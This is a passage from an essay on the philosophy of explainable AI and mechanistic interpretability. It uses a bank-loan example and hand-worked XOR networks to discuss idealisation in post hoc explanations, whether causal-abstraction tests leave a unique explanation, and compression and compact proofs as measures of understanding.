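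Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods of this sort idealisations. Even someone who insists on truth can accept many of them. Strevens interprets setting the attraction between molecules to zero as a way of saying that it makes no important difference, which is true. Other cases are harder for him. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Biologists explain this with a game in which selfishness does better in a single round but mutual help does better over many. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, although population size and sexual reproduction both affect evolution. The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that the model leaves these factors out precisely because they matter, so that the effect of mutual help stands out.

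All this bears on the best-known objection to post hoc explanation, which is that it only rationalises. Boris Babic and colleagues, who work on the regulation of AI in medicine, call its benefits "fool's gold" and the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher gives the objection a more careful form:

1. A post hoc explanation is a model that computes a different function from the original.
2. It also matches the original's outputs imperfectly.
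3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide much understanding of the original.
4. So post hoc explanations don't provide much understanding.

He grants the first two premises. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they could not be otherwise, because if an explanation matched the original perfectly, one could use it and throw the original away. The loan example suggests that she is right about what the bank should do, but wrong if she concludes that explanations must be false. If the analyst discovered that the network tests only debts and savings, the bank could, and probably should, replace the network with those two tests. The tests would still be a true explanation of why the network rejected Ben.

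Fleisher rejects the third premise because the ideal gas law has both defects too, yet provides understanding. He then argues that LIME, which fits a simple weighted formula around a single decision, departs from its target in the same ways as a good scientific model. LIME simplifies, producing a formula that anyone can work through by hand. It flags what makes no difference, for example by greying out the irrelevant parts of a picture. It also picks out one pattern among many, the effect of small changes to this application, because those are the changes an applicant can make.

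I think this reply answers the objection as stated, because the two defects alone don't distinguish LIME from respectable science. The reply doesn't show that any particular explanation provides understanding, and Fleisher doesn't claim it does. He acknowledges that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which inputs mattered, and that many current uses may not be well supported.

His comparison with science may also overrate post hoc methods. He says that we are in roughly the same position with these explanations as with scientific models, because we have no way to understand bat evolution or the climate except through models. But a developer can rerun a network with one factor changed, which nobody can do with the evolution of bats. It seems reasonable to tolerate fewer falsehoods in explanations that are so easy to check.

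### When a simplification is an error

By Fleisher's signs, the falsehood in the loan rules is fairly clearly a plain mistake rather than an idealisation. The rules are simple, but he concedes that simplicity counts for little by itself, because it is easy to invent a simple falsehood. Their flagging is backwards, since they leave out savings, which decide the outcome for every applicant with acceptable debts, and include home ownership, which decides nothing. The departure from the truth was also not deliberate. The analyst chose to have only three rules, but she did not choose to misrepresent the role of home ownership.

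The rules also fail the condition for understanding that Fleisher adopts, at least where Ben is concerned. It requires information about causal patterns, and he explains causes through interventions: $X$ is a cause of $Y$ if changing $X$, without touching anything else that affects $Y$, changes $Y$ across a range of circumstances. Debt passes this test. Home ownership fails it. (His condition is only sufficient, so he could still allow that the officer understands Ben's rejection in some other way.)

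LIME would have avoided the mistake, because it tests the network on altered versions of Ben's application, and these would show that home ownership has no effect. It would reveal that his savings were the reason for his rejection only if some of those versions gave him savings of at least €5,000. A focus on small changes can therefore be an idealisation in one case and an error in another.

A more general test is whether the causes an explanation names still matter once its falsehoods are corrected. Physicists can add terms to the gas law for the size and attraction of molecules, which turns it into the van der Waals equation, and temperature and volume still affect pressure. We would expect mutual help to still matter in a more realistic model of the bats. In each of the analyst's five mismatches, savings and home ownership do not go together. Once she adds savings to the rules, she still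 needs the debt rule but no longer needs home ownership. The debt rule was incomplete, which makes it an idealisation at worst. "He rents" was an error, because the cause it named no longer matters after the correction.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, proposes a middle position called bounded factivity, which is "truth within explicitly acknowledged limits and simplifications". This works well for the debt rule, which the analyst can describe as right about every applicant with high debts and incomplete about the rest. For the home ownership rules, she can say only that they predict the network's decisions well as long as homeowners have savings, which is true but doesn't explain why the network rejected anyone.

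Oh also appeals to human experts, whose explanations of their own decisions are often reconstructions after the fact. We trust good chess players and doctors anyway, so Oh asks why we shouldn't trust post hoc explanations too. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because a doctor's record of correct diagnoses gives us reason to trust her next diagnosis but little reason to trust her account of how she reached it. A post hoc explanation corresponds to that account.

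A better point in Oh's paper is that scientists should distinguish the phenomenon, the model of it, and the explanation of the model. Here the phenomenon is who repays their loans. Homeowners might well repay more often. The three rules could then give an economist a good hypothesis to test on borrowers, even though the rules are wrong about the network.

### Understandable instead of explainable

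Philosophers usually expect explanations to be true, so one option is to stop using the word for accounts of AI systems that aren't. Páez thinks that people who want to keep the word must stipulate a new meaning, drop the requirement of truth, or accept that the word has no single meaning in machine learning. He prefers the last option and would welcome many methods, whatever they are called, as long as they provide understanding. He calls this "understandable AI".

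He measures understanding by success in using a system, and he expects it to come mainly from simple models that imitate the whole system. He says these models need only be "true enough", in Elgin's phrase, and "causal enough" for the context. A scientist needs a detailed map of the causes, but in other contexts a small decision tree may be enough, with "a higher tolerance for spurious correlations". By this standard the three rules don't help Ben, but they are adequate for a manager who wants to forecast how many loans the bank will approve, because they approve 38 of the 100 applicants and the network approves 39.

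Dropping the word "explainable" makes the aim more honest but settles little. Someone still has to decide how much spurious correlation is too much for a given audience, which is the old question about truth.

One of Páez's main examples, short lists of if-then rules for estimating the risk of a stroke, is better evidence for Rudin's advice to use a simple model in the first place. The lists predict strokes directly instead of imitating an opaque model, and they performed about as well as some more complex methods trained on the same data.

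Could a formal theory decide between the accounts? Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, develops a logic in which understanding comes in levels. The formula $U_i^n\varphi$ means that person $i$ meets the $n$th standard for understanding why $\varphi$ is true, and $K_j\varphi$ means that person $j$ knows that $\varphi$. To reach level $n$, a person needs a single explanation of at least that grade which is available in every situation they consider possible. When there are $\kappa$ levels, "$i$ understands why $\varphi$ better than $j$" comes to this:

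$$(i \succ j)\varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; K_j\varphi \wedge \bigvee_{m=1}^{\kappa}\left(U_i^m\varphi \wedge \neg U_j^m\varphi\right)$$

In words, $j$ knows that $\varphi$, and there is at least one level that $i$ reaches and $j$ does not.

Wei leaves open what makes one standard higher than another, which is exactly what is in dispute in the loan example. The officer can predict most of the network's decisions but is wrong about savings. A colleague knows that the network rejected Ben because of his savings, but she doesn't know how it treats debt, so she predicts poorly. In Wei's logic, anyone who meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones. Prediction and knowledge of the reason therefore can't both be levels on one scale, because each person meets a standard that the other fails.

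The logic is also silent on factivity in the sense that matters here. Wei discusses a condition called explanation factivity, but it requires only that the fact to be explained is true. Ben's rejection is a fact, so nothing in the formal rules stops someone from entering "he rents" as an explanation of it. What the logic does provide is a precise way to state a comparison once people have agreed on the standards. (A related idea that Wei mentions, that understanding is a kind of compression, says more about what might make one explanation better than another.)

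### Which explanations pass

For Ana's rejection the accounts nearly agree, and for Ben's they don't:

| Account | Ana: "your debts are too high" | Ben: "you rent" |
|---|---|---|
| Strevens | passes, if the officer grasps it | fails |
| Khalifa | passes, if her grounds are reliable | fails |
| Hills | passes, if she can handle similar cases | fails |
| De Regt | passes | passes on past applications, fails once someone experiments |
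| Speith and colleagues | passes for predicting, intervening and explaining | passes for predicting only |
| Fleisher | passes, if she can use it | does not meet his sufficient condition |
| Elgin, Páez | passes | good enough for a forecast, not for advice |

The practical harm falls mostly on people like Ben. Suppose he takes the officer's explanation seriously, spends his €1,000 on moving costs and a deposit (with help from his parents), and applies again as a homeowner. The network rejects him again. The bank can still truthfully report that its explanations match 95% of its decisions. If a regulator asks only for "explainable" decisions, the bank can choose an account of understanding that its explanations satisfy, and it has good reason to choose one that requires only accurate prediction.

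A complete list of the network's weights is correct, so it meets Strevens's condition on the explanation, but it fails his condition on the person because no loan officer can grasp it. It also gives a loan officer none of the abilities that Hills or Speith and colleagues require.

The best explanation for Ben is one true sentence saying that he would have got the loan with €4,000 more in savings. It tells him what to change and gives the real reason for his rejection, so it does well on most of the accounts. Páez objects that sentences like this tell people how to change an output but not why it changes, and he cites experiments in which they did little to help people predict a system's advice. Ben's sentence is nearly useless for predicting the network's decisions, so it won't help the officer with the other 99 applicants. For her purposes, Páez would probably prefer a decision tree, and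 the three rules are a small one. They predict the network's decisions 95 times out of 100 but give Ben the wrong advice.

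## Whether interpretability's own tests pick out one correct explanation

A developer can easily settle the disagreement about Ben's loan by rerunning the bank's network with only the entry for home ownership changed. The decision stays the same, which rules out "he rents" as the explanation. Perhaps interpretability researchers can settle every such dispute with similar tests. If the tests left exactly one correct explanation of each behaviour, philosophers could still disagree about what it takes to grasp an explanation, but their disagreement would not affect which explanation is right. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a mathematical account of how simple causal models relate to complicated ones, expresses a version of this hope. It suggests that matching a neural network to a causal model that people can read could provide "a gold standard kind of interpretability".

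Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a similar hope on philosophical grounds. They think a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, in the computations that lead from input to output. On this view, a researcher's explanation can be right or wrong, and explanatory faithfulness measures its accuracy by how closely its intermediate values match the network's at each layer.

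They also hold that the ur-explanation is unique. Their argument borrows from a well-known defence of scientific realism: if our best theories were far from the truth, their success in predicting new phenomena would be a miracle, so they are probably close to the truth. Networks also succeed on new cases, so what they have learned probably corresponds to real structure in their data. The same reasoning applies to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of intervening on them, it probably roughly matches what the network does, since its success would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

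This is a decent reason to trust an explanation that does well on such demanding tests, but a poor reason to believe that only one explanation could. If a second explanation did equally well, we would have the same reason to think it was close to the truth. A network does have a unique explanation in one sense, since each input produces one definite list of activations. But that list is no more useful than the printout of weights, and the hope was for a unique description at the level of algorithms.

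Even if only one algorithm passed interpretability's tests, people might not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about "alien concepts", which a network relies on but which nobody can translate into human terms. According to their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, such concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence up to some level of complexity, which they leave undefined. In its weak form, people can understand most of it. They give no argument for either form and invite others to prove or refute them. Interpretability's technical tests can't settle the matter on their own, because they don't involve a person trying to understand anything.

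### Circuits first or algorithms first

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic interpretability's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one setting of its parameters. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one for the behaviour that passes the accepted tests. Méloux and colleagues sort the field's methods into two strategies, based on whether researchers look first for a circuit or for an algorithm.

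A researcher who starts with a circuit looks for a part of the network that behaves like the whole. She removes everything else, runs what is left, and measures the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. If the error is zero, she tries to interpret each neuron in the circuit, for instance as a logic gate such as AND. Her interpretation must be consistent, meaning that running the network for one step and then translating the activations into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm for one step.

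A researcher can start with a guess at the algorithm a network uses, then search for places in the network that could hold the algorithm's intermediate values. She tests each place with an interchange intervention, in which she replaces its activation with the one from a different input, makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

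An algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it matches the network under all the relevant interventions. The central idea of *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical foundation for interpretability work, is that the network and the algorithm "have the same counterfactual behavior". Changing an intermediate value in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding value in the network, and the two also match when no value is changed.

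### XOR by hand

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute it. The overlap algorithm computes $p = (x \text{ OR } y)$ and $q = (x \text{ AND } y)$, then outputs $p \text{ AND NOT } q$. The one-sided algorithm computes $r = (x \text{ AND NOT } y)$ and $s = (\text{NOT } x \text{ AND } y)$, then outputs $r \text{ OR } s$.

| $x, y$ | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | $s$ | Output of both |
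|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms give the same output for every input, so nobody can tell them apart from their outputs alone. But their intermediate values differ. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate values are 1 in the overlap algorithm and 0 in the one-sided algorithm.

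Suppose a network has five hidden neurons. Each neuron, including the output, gives 1 if the sum it receives is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

- In the first layer, $a$ receives $x - y$, $b$ receives $y - x$, and $c$ receives $x + y - 1$.
- In the second layer, $d$ receives $a + b + c$, and $e$ receives $c - a - b$.
- The output neuron receives $d - e$.

On all four inputs, $a$ and $b$ have the same values as $r$ and $s$, so the one-sided algorithm seems to be in the first layer. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on (1, 0), where $a$ is 1, and pasting that value into a run on (1, 1), where $a$ would normally be 0. The algorithm predicts an output of 1, because $r$ is now 1. In the network, $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, so $d$ receives 2 and gives 1, $e$ receives 0 and gives 0, and the output is 1, as predicted. Every other swap also matches the algorithm's prediction,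 because the output is 1 exactly when $a$ or $b$ is 1, whatever $c$ is, so the one-sided algorithm gets a perfect score.

The overlap algorithm does too. On all four inputs, $d$ and $e$ have the same values as $p$ and $q$, and the network's last step computes $d \text{ AND NOT } e$. If we paste $e = 1$ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 0.

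The test does rule out some algorithms. Suppose we strip the network down to $a$, $b$ and an output neuron that receives $a + b$. It still computes XOR, but the overlap algorithm now fails the test. Its $p$ has to be 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), but $a$ and $b$ are 0 for both inputs, so nothing in the hidden layer could stand for $p$.

The larger network can fairly be described as working out $r$ and $s$ first and then $p$ and $q$. This account is the only one of the three that gives values for both layers, so it fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition best, but it is nearly as long as the list of neurons. A researcher who had thought of only one of the algorithms would find that one in the network, get a perfect score, and have no reason to look further.

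### How many explanations survive

Méloux and colleagues checked every possible circuit in a small network trained to compute XOR, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, making 45,543 explanations in total. For the algorithm-first strategy, they tried only two candidate algorithms. Both mapped perfectly onto the network, with 159 perfect mappings between them, excluding any contained in another mapping.

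They had decided in advance that an explanation should account for this network's input-output behaviour. They counted two explanations as incompatible if they gave different algorithms, or if they placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Disagreement about location seems much less serious for someone who mainly wants to know how the network computes XOR. The 159 mappings cover only two algorithms, so most of that number comes from differences in location. The whole number still matters to an engineer who wants to repair the network, because she also needs to know where the algorithm is.

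As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable.

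One experiment gives some hope that a network could have a single explanation. When networks were trained to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per network fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. The researchers had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, with fewer to spare for each task. Large language models perform an enormous number of tasks, so this effect might reduce the problem considerably for them. However, the number of explanations would have to fall much more steeply than it did in the experiment to leave just one.

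They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and examined only its last few layers, which were small. These contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the earlier layers contain one, and none if they don't. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the larger network has many valid circuits, but it does rule out there being exactly one.

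Still, these are toy networks, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models, which seems reasonable but leaves open whether it does.

### Circuits in language models

Researchers have since found several circuits for the same task in language models too, but they disagree about how much this matters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports almost non-overlapping circuits that can each do a task faithfully on their own. One suggested reason is that the number of possible sub-networks grows so fast with a model's size that it would be surprising if only one worked.

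Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, continuing "A B C D … A B C" with D. The items to copy came from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a mixed control group. The researchers searched for a circuit three times in each condition with each model, which gave 75 circuits. The search method goes through the connections one by one and removes those that make little difference. The circuits for rare items were systematically larger, as if the models had a special mechanism for them.

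Further tests suggested otherwise. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band also improved performance on the other bands. In every model but the smallest, a core that most of the bands shared was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check on their methods, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two truly different rules, and the same tests detected that difference. They conclude that the search picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. On this evidence, two researchers with different wiring diagrams might well be describing the same computation. (The study didn't look for differences at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component.)

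*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for its circuits. The study varied seven defensible choices of method and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It focuses on explanations filed with regulators. If a bank can get a different circuit by making another defensible choice, the circuit it files reflects its analyst's choices as well as the network.

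Sometimes the variety of explanations comes from the model itself. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may use different mechanisms on different examples of one task, and that standard methods merge these into a single circuit. Several explanations can then be true, each for different inputs, much as Ana was rejected because of her debts and Ben because of his savings.

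A model can also contain separate groups of neurons that each produce the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from an easier question that asked only about the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, this made the model rank the first step's answer (Simba) above the correct one (Scar). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce this change alone.

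This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after looking at some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, the number of explanations depends on the question as well as on the model. When a model has two sets of neurons that can each do the job, finding both is a discovery about the model, and a test that allowed only one would be worse.

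### Whether stricter tests would help

Méloux and colleagues suggest returning to the full theory of causal abstraction, which is stricter than interchange accuracy because it requires an explanation to account for all of a network's states. Such a rule would exclude both short algorithms in the made-up XOR network and keep the longer account that covers both layers.

The theory is also permissive about how an algorithm's variables correspond to parts of a network. In the XOR example, each variable corresponded to one neuron. Larger networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers first re-express the activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, then make the swap and convert the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak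 assumptions any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that does the task.

One of these assumptions is that no layer loses information about the input. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations and do the algorithm's computation itself. The overlap algorithm could be ruled out for the stripped-down XOR network only because the hidden layer gave (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same activations. Sutter and colleagues argue that transformers almost certainly give different inputs different activations, at least before training and ignoring rounding.

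Their experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm can choose the right name by checking the order in which the names appear. With complicated alignment maps, this algorithm aligned perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training, so a perfect alignment score can't explain how they do it.

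The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In their experiments, however, Sutter and colleagues learned their maps from data and tested them on held-out examples.

Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which treat each variable as one or a few directions in activation space. With this restriction, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score on the task with the names. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that they don't always. Without the restriction, researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. So a perfect score is evidence about a network only given an assumption about how networks store information, and the score can't justify that assumption.

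Some results are positive. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm identifies a causal abstraction of a system, provided the system's causal graph has a low-rank structure. This assumption suits systems in which many small parts, such as genes or neurons, do similar jobs. If researchers could show independently that a language model has this structure, that would be a substantial step towards identifying a single correct explanation of the model.

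*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but probably not sufficient. It objects that an algorithm either is an abstraction of a network or isn't. A yes-or-no test like this can't show that an explanation is partial, or that one explanation is better than another.

### Whether there has to be one

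Williams and colleagues think that the search for a single correct explanation rests on an unexamined assumption. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, and a part with a simple role at one level often has its own mechanism at the level below. Interpretability researchers face a similar situation with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One broad feature may split into several narrow ones, depending on the researcher's settings. Researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no unique set to find, and that we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context.

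They are probably right about features that split, since dividing a feature into finer ones doesn't contradict the original description. But Méloux and colleagues held both the purpose and the type of simplification fixed to exclude such harmless variety, and many explanations still passed their tests. Pluralism explains why a developer and a regulator might want different explanations. It helps less when two researchers have the same purpose and get incompatible answers. The criterion also mentions "causal understanding", so anyone who applies it needs some idea of what that is.

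In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two published explanations of how a model performs the same algorithmic task, which both appear valid but are inconsistent with each other. They propose choosing between such explanations by their virtues, or properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, unification (connecting many observations) and fruitfulness (success on data that wasn't available when the explanation was made). They see particular promise in methods that score an explanation by the mathematical proof it makes possible.

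Testing for fruitfulness is a good way to expose explanations that only fit old data, such as loan rules that fail at a new branch. The simplest explanation is harder to identify because different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

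Which of the two XOR algorithms is simpler depends on what we count. They are equally simple if we count intermediate variables, since each has two. If we count operations, the overlap algorithm is simpler, with four (two ANDs, an OR and a NOT) to the one-sided algorithm's five. But if "greater than" also counts as a basic operation, each takes three, since we can write them as $(x \text{ OR } y) > (x \text{ AND } y)$ and $(x > y) \text{ OR } (y > x)$. The simpler algorithm also may not be the one a network uses. The stripped-down network with only $a$ and $b$ uses the one-sided algorithm, which takes more operations when only AND, OR and NOT are allowed.

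Another virtue on their list comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks good explanations are hard to vary. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its accuracy by more than it adds in complexity. Formally, it is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log(\mathrm{Acc}(E)) - k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the data given the explanation and $k(E)$ is its complexity. This is a sensible way to penalise explanations that survive through ad hoc patches. It can't guarantee uniqueness, though, because a function can have many local maxima, and two quite different explanations could each be at the top of one.

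Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, look for better discipline in neuroscience, which has had similar problems for decades. They begin from the point that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

- Treat the choice of what to study (neurons, features, circuits) as a hypothesis.
- Separate information that a network contains from information that it uses.
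- Separate showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Work out how the parts depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and return to the original choice of object if necessary.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why it is worth testing what neurons do separately from whether a model depends on them. When he set 12 selected neurons in a small language model to zero, its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The effect carried over to new questions. By common standards, these look like neurons for recalling capitals. But when he replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, and he found no evidence that the signal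 had anything to do with any particular city.

Principles like these would expose many weak explanations, and looking for what stays the same fits well with the core that Makou and colleagues found. But the principles would not always leave a single explanation. Hu and colleagues accept that a search for stable structure may find several levels of description that capture different parts of a mechanism. They also say that the right level depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, which she has to decide before the tests begin.

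### Choosing among the survivors

Purpose does much of the choosing. Anyone who only wants to know what the made-up XOR network will output can use either algorithm. An engineer who wants to know whether she can delete neuron $c$ should use the one-sided algorithm. It needs only $a$ and $b$, so it correctly implies that the network will work without $c$. But if a fault leaves neuron $e$ stuck at 1, the overlap algorithm is the one to use, because it implies that the output will always be 0, while the one-sided algorithm has no variable for $e$. Neither engineer needs to decide which explanation is the correct one. (A more radical proposal is to judge explanations by their usefulness alone.)

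Researchers also choose between explanations partly on the basis of their assumptions about networks. A researcher who believes that networks store information as directions will reject an algorithm that can be aligned with the network only through a complicated map, while one who doubts this may keep it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They hold that the ur-explanation is unique, but think that the best explanation of it depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it, including how much precision she needs.

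A researcher who simply wants to understand how a network works has less to go on. She can learn the whole account of a five-neuron network, but she has to leave almost everything out of an account of a language model, and theories of understanding differ on what to leave out. Strevens would let her drop whatever makes no important difference to the behaviour, such as neuron $c$. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski measure understanding by the what-if questions a person can answer, so she would have a reason to keep $c$, since someone might ask what happens to $d$ and $e$ without it. Elgin would ask what the account is for, and the researcher may have no answer except that she wants to understand.

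She also has to decide whether it matters that other explanations passed the same tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may want a unique explanation partly out of a psychological need for a definite conclusion, and a neat but false explanation could satisfy that need. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. A physicist who knows both surely understands mechanics at least as well as one who knows only one. If understanding a network is similar, a researcher who finds two algorithms that pass every test has lost nothing by finding the second. But if understanding requires knowing the algorithm the network really uses, and it can use only one of the two, she doesn't yet know whether she understands the network, and she can't find out by running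 the same tests again.

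## Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A researcher who understands a network well can predict what it will do while leaving most of it out of her account. This suggests measuring understanding by how much a person can leave out. In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that understanding something means having a compact representation of it from which one can work out the information one needs. For example, someone who notices that the list 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 10,000 contains the squares of the numbers from 1 to 100 can recover any entry, and continue the list, without memorising a hundred numbers.

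The obvious objection is that a zip file compresses a textbook without enlightening anyone. The computer that makes the file understands the textbook no better for it, and a student has to unpack the file to learn anything from it. Strong compression even makes a text harder to follow, because it removes the repetitions a reader could have recognised and leaves something that looks like random noise. Wilkenfeld can reply that understanding requires compressed information in a form that a mind can use. But his account then depends heavily on what "use" means, and philosophers who think understanding consists of abilities will say that compression is only a means to those abilities.

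Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) take a similar approach to AI models in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They liken a model's interpretability to its description length, which is roughly the length of the shortest complete description of it. They consider Newton's law of gravity equally interpretable whatever the value of its constant, because its form stays the same. But they don't think interpretability is enough for science, because a physicist also has to connect the model to what physicists already know. People can often inspect what a network has learned from images without being able to relate it to anything physical.

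A network can also have a short description that nobody has found. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a 2025 paper on the theory of learning, estimates how far a network can be compressed. The length of a model's description, when the model is fitted to $n$ examples, grows roughly as $\lambda \log n$. In simple statistical models $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, but it is smaller in what statisticians call singular models, which include neural networks. The paper concludes that singular models may be much more compressible than their parameter counts suggest, but its estimate does not provide the shorter description.

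Description length has been more directly useful in choosing a sparse autoencoder's list of features. In 2024 Ayonrinde and two colleagues preferred the shortest description in bits to the one with the fewest active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that this prevented unwanted splitting of features, gave a principled way to choose how many features to list, and left a unique explanation. That uniqueness depends on the choice of measure, so it doesn't show that the network has only one correct description.

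### Proving how well a network does

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed judging an explanation of a network by how much it shortens the work of proving something about that network. A zip file of the network's weights would fail this test. It saves storage, but anyone who wants to know how often the network is right still has to unpack the file and run the network on every input.

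What they prove is a lower bound $b$ on the network's average score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(l,\mathcal{M}(t))] \ge b$$

Here $t$ is an input, $l$ is the right answer for it, and $\mathcal{M}(t)$ is the network's output. The function $f$ scores the output, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\mathcal{D}$ gives the probability of each input. If all inputs are equally likely, a bound of 0.95 guarantees that the network gets at least 95% of them right.

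Each proof has two parts. One is a general mathematical argument that a certain program never overstates the score of any network with this design. The other is a complete record of running that program on one particular network. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues use its length as the length of the proof, which they estimate by counting arithmetic operations. They measure a proof's tightness by dividing $b$ by the network's true score. It is easy to do well on one measure alone, since proving that the score is at least 0 takes no work, and running the network on every input gives the exact score but makes the proof enormously long. A good explanation should give a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof.

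A proof must allow for everything the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation test tries one setting of the unexplained parts, such as zero, but a proof has to hold at every setting they could have, so Gross and colleagues assume the worst one. Suppose that the right answer leads by 5 points on the explained parts alone. If the researcher can show that the rest changes that lead by at most 3 points, she has proved that the network is right on that input. If she can show only that the change is at most 6, she has to count the input as a failure, even if the real change is 0.2. Calculating the real change would take the work that the short proof was meant to avoid.

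### The largest of four numbers

The networks in the main experiment read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They are one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no blocks of neurons. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, few enough to try them all, so Gross and colleagues could compare every proof with the true score. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, which on average got 99.92% of inputs right.

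The networks learned to attend most to the largest number and copy whatever they attend to into the output. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1, so if the input is 50, 49, 10, 3, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Accuracy barely changed when Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. The networks also have a direct path from the last number to the output, but it has little effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 2,401 of the nearly 17 million inputs contain no larger number.

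Here are three of the proofs, with the averages over all 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed score $b$ | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 0.9992 | about $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | about $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 0.9531 | about $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | about $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 0.702 | about $2^{13}$ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and uses no knowledge of how it works.

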